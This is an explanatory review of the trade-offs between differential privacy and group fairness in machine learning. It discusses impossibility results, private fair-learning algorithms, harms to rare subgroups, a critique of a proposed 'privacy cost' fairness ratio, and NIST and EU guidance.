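1. Suppose a private algorithm has some chance of producing a particular classifier from one dataset. Changing one record can divide that chance by at most e^ε, which never makes it zero. By changing records one at a time, we can reach any other dataset, so the algorithm has some chance of producing the same classifier from every dataset.
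2. Unless the classifier gives everyone the same answer, it rejects someone in one group and accepts someone in the other. Now imagine a population of people just like these two. Most of the first group would repay a loan and most of the second would not, with a few exceptions in each. The classifier rejects everyone in the first group who would repay and accepts everyone in the second who would, so the true positive rates are 0% and 100%.

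The algorithm might produce this classifier for this population, so it cannot guarantee fairness. Only a classifier that gives everyone the same answer avoids this problem, and even that classifier can be more accurate for one group than another. If everyone in one group would repay a loan and nobody in the other would, accepting everyone is correct for all of the first group and none of the second.

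The theorem holds for any finite ε because it counts even a tiny chance of unfairness as a failure. If two datasets differ in 1,000 records and ε is 1, a classifier that training is certain to produce from the first dataset may have only about a 1 in 10^434 chance of being produced from the second. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that on some populations, requiring exactly equal true positive rates rules out useful accuracy even without a privacy requirement.

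### Nearly equal, with a small risk of failure

Cummings and colleagues also proved that a private algorithm can be approximately fair with high probability. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two algorithms that do this for equalised odds. The simpler one adjusts the predictions of a finished model:

1. Train a classifier without using group membership.
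2. Count how many people in each group have each combination of prediction and true outcome.
3. Add Laplace noise to the counts.
4. Use the noisy counts to choose how often to change each group's predictions, so that error rates are nearly equal and overall error is as low as possible.

With probability at least 1 − β, privacy adds no more than this to the permitted gap in true or false positive rates:

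8K / (nε − 4K), where K = ln(4 × number of groups / β)

n is the number of people with the relevant outcome in the smaller of the two groups compared. The table uses two groups, ε = 1 and a 5% chance of failure.

| People with the relevant outcome in the smaller group | Largest addition to the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 51 points |
| 500 | 8.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points |
| 5,000 | 0.8 points |

These are worst-case limits, and the usual effect should be much smaller because the noise changes each count by only two people on average. With 50,000 records in total, privacy adds at most 0.5 points to the overall error, compared with the same adjustment without noise.

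The simpler algorithm does not contradict the impossibility theorem because it guarantees fairness with probability 1 − β instead of always. Agarwal and *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) both explain that these algorithms are consistent with the theorem because they allow δ to be above zero, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the simpler algorithm has δ = 0.

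The guarantee is narrower than those in most of the experiments above. It protects each person's group membership but not necessarily the rest of their record. The method measures fairness on the training data, and it requires knowing each new applicant's group, which may be illegal.

Jagielski and colleagues' other algorithm avoids that last problem. It repeatedly trains a classifier, measures the differences in error rates with added noise, and increases the penalty on the largest differences. A setting, B, caps the penalty. Raising B lowers the 1/B term in the limit on unfairness but raises the limit on error in proportion. A developer could reduce the error by running more rounds if privacy weren't required, but with privacy more rounds require more noise in each, so the developer has to trade fairness against accuracy. Both limits rise as the smallest group shrinks.

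### Data with many rare subgroups

A minority may consist of many small subgroups that have little in common. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022) study this case in *How unfair is private learning?*, using a population like Feldman's, with a few common subgroups and many rare ones. They measure unfairness as the error rate on rare subgroups minus the overall error rate.

They proved that for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are populations on which a private algorithm has an overall error of at most 2.5% but does at least 50 points worse on the rare subgroups. This result assumes the algorithm makes no mistakes on subgroups that appear more than once in its training data. A more general theorem allows some mistakes on common subgroups but, like Feldman's calculation, assumes that one subgroup's label gives no information about another's.

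A simple algorithm from the paper shows why strict privacy harms rare subgroups. It randomly flips some of the training labels, then gives each subgroup its most common label. At ε = 0.1 it has to flip 47.5% of them. With two possible labels, the chance of getting a subgroup wrong is:

| Training examples from the subgroup | Chance of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 100 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 6% |
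| 6,000 | under 0.01% |

Sanyal and colleagues give an example with 100,000 training records and 100,000 rare subgroups that together make up 20% of the population. Each rare subgroup has 0.2 records on average, so most are missing from the data and any algorithm has to guess their labels. The error on rare subgroups would be about 41% without privacy and is about 50% with the private algorithm, so most of the error would occur even without privacy.

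The result changes if the same 20% consists of only 2,000 subgroups, with ten records each on average. Ordinary training could then learn almost all of them, while the private algorithm would still be wrong on them about 44% of the time. Its overall accuracy would be about 91%, which could easily hide these errors.

The general theorem covers only data like that in the first example, where rare subgroups have at most one record each on average. At least 37% of these subgroups are missing from the training data, so part of the predicted gap would exist even without privacy. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that some real datasets may allow a better balance.

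Extremely strict privacy can narrow the gap again, because the model starts to fail on common subgroups too. In the example above, the theorem about this effect applies only when ε is below 0.0001.

The experiments mostly followed the same pattern. On small colour photographs and law school records, stricter privacy (a lower ε) came with a wider gap among models with good overall accuracy, but the gap was small when ε was so low that the model barely worked. On celebrity faces, overall accuracy stayed high throughout, and the gap widened steadily as ε fell.

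Subgroup size did not fully explain who lost accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues divided the celebrity faces in two ways, each using a different set of 11 attributes. Subgroup sizes were similar in both divisions, but private training greatly reduced accuracy on the small subgroups in only one.

### Judging outcomes by exposure

All these results concern fairness in the model's predictions. Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, argues that a group whose data leaks more should receive more benefit in return. The paper calls this leakage a "privacy cost", which is different from the accuracy a group loses under a defence. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020) had already weighed fairness in the information people reveal against fairness in predictions.

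Naidu's criterion compares this ratio between groups:

share of the group with a positive prediction / overfitting on the group

Overfitting, measured as training accuracy minus test accuracy, is used as a proxy for exposure. Naidu normally replaces values below 0.1 percentage points with 0.1 to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose a lender approves 30% of both groups, and overfitting is 2 points for group A and 4 for group B. The ratios of approval rate to overfitting are then 15 and 7.5. To make them equal, the lender would have to raise group B's approval rate to 60% or cut group A's to 15%.

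Naidu proves that two groups can have equal ratios and equal approval rates only if their overfitting is equal. The proof is one line of algebra. If both groups have approval rate R, and R divided by A's overfitting equals R divided by B's, the two overfitting figures must be equal. This assumes R is above zero and both figures are at or above the minimum. The same algebra would work with any other quantity in the denominator, so the proof does not show that this ratio is the right standard.

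When a positive prediction is harmful, the criterion would do the opposite of compensating the more exposed group. In the COMPAS data, a positive prediction is that someone will be arrested again, so equal ratios would require more of these predictions for that group. Naidu says that the meaning of a difference depends on the setting, but keeps equal ratios as the definition of fairness.

Naidu presents compensation as one of several ethical positions, and as second best to equalising exposure directly. Naidu also argues that DP-SGD offers no control over each group's exposure. This is true of standard DP-SGD, but Yang and colleagues' variant adjusts clipping by group.

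### Does overfitting measure exposure?

Naidu tested the measure on four datasets, with 50 training runs at each privacy setting, and compared it with a membership attack based on the model's loss. The attack's AUROC never exceeded 0.512, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

Across 72 combinations of group, dataset and privacy setting, overfitting and attack success had a correlation of 0.83. The correlation falls to about 0.5 without two of those combinations, both from a model trained on online biographies without privacy protection.

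The measure also has to identify which group is more exposed, and it often did not. In the published figures, the group with more overfitting was also the group on which the attack worked better in 24 of 36 comparisons. In eight the attack worked better on the other group, and the remaining four had ties. For race in the Adult data, overfitting was always higher for non-white people, but the attack worked equally well on both groups or slightly better on white people.

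Naidu reports better agreement. The two versions of the ratio favour the same group in 32 of 36 comparisons. But both versions use the same positive prediction rates, so if those rates differ a lot between groups, the ratios will usually favour the same group whatever the exposure is.

From the COMPAS results, Naidu concludes that African-American defendants suffer a "double disadvantage" of greater exposure and worse outcomes. But with privacy at ε between 0.5 and 10, average overfitting was 0.60 to 0.68 points for African-American defendants and 0.58 to 0.65 for everyone else. Chance alone would produce figures this large. Because Naidu counts negative overfitting as zero, random differences between training and test data do not cancel out. If each group has about half of the 6,172 people, a model that did not overfit would still show an average of about 0.7 points. The difference in Naidu's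 ratio therefore comes mainly from the predictions.

On the Adult data, training without privacy is fairest for race when measured by the ratio, while training with ε of 5 or 10 is fairest when measured by equal outcome rates. Naidu calls this reversal robust to the choice of minimum. But when the minimum rises from 0.1 to 1 point, training without privacy goes from having the smallest difference in the ratio to having the largest.

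Naidu also argues that any inequity the ratio detects is real, because overfitting is an upper limit on the simple attack's success. But a group with a higher limit is not necessarily more exposed, and stronger attacks can exceed the limit. Naidu suggests that developers who can run a stronger attack use its results instead.

### The need for group labels

Developers need to know who belongs to each group to compare groups and to check whether any repair has worked. Some repairs also need this information for training.

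Those labels are sensitive, and the law may restrict their use. Jagielski and colleagues cite US rules against using race in consumer credit scoring and EU limits on collecting racial data.

One proposed solution is secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that would let a lender and a regulator train a model together without the lender seeing anyone's race. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the finished model could still reveal people's race. A support vector machine, for example, stores some of its training records. If those records include race, anyone who can inspect the model can see it.

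One proposal is for the regulator to train the model with differential privacy for race. The lender could still guess race from patterns such as where people live, but the model would reveal little more about any one person's race.

Organisations can also collect noisy statistics about each group instead of individual labels. Partnership on AI's *A Sociotechnical Examination of Differentially Private Federated Statistics* considers this as a way to assess fairness, and advises organisations to agree first on what fairness means in their context. But at ε = 0.1, counts are off by ten people on average, so a developer could not reliably measure the error rate for a group of 40.

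### Groups too small to check

Combining attributes quickly produces groups too small to audit. The 11 attributes that Sanyal and colleagues used for celebrity faces define 2,048 possible subgroups. The test set has about 20,000 images, or roughly ten per subgroup. An accuracy of 80% measured on ten images has a margin of error of about 25 points, so an audit could easily miss a large accuracy gap between subgroups.

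Sanyal and colleagues dealt with this by pooling all the rare subgroups, which gives a more reliable average but can hide a subgroup that does much worse than the others. Auditing by race alone or sex alone has the same weakness.

Even when the gap between groups is measured well, it may have closed only because the model became too inaccurate to be useful, as with the hospital records. Naidu trained models to tell professors from nurses by their online biographies. At ε = 0.1, the difference between men and women in the rate of "professor" predictions fell from 52 percentage points to 8, but accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

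### What official guidance asks for

In the draft of its guidelines on differential privacy, NIST (2023) warned that noise can create or magnify three kinds of bias:

- Systemic bias puts some social groups at a disadvantage.
- Human bias comes from how people interpret results, such as distrusting a count because it is negative.
- Statistical bias makes results too high or too low on average.

The draft illustrates systemic bias with population counts by race from one US census district. At ε = 1, the margin of error in the count of American Indians was larger than their population. The draft also describes a classifier that predicted people's type of housing more accurately for the majority race than for all other races combined. It gives no results for a model trained without privacy protection, so this example does not show that privacy caused the difference.

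In its draft, NIST asks organisations to measure the statistical bias in anything they release, and to consider the side effects of corrections such as replacing negative counts with zero. To reduce relative error, it recommends analysing large groups, which does not help anyone who needs results for a small group. NIST describes finding and reducing systemic bias as an open research area.

The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, March 2025), is worded more precisely. When NIST announced it, co-author Gary Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." That balance is especially difficult for small groups, which may need more noise but also lose the most accuracy from it.

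Naidu notes that neither the NIST guideline nor the bias-monitoring rules in Article 10 of the EU AI Act explicitly address how privacy exposure differs between groups.
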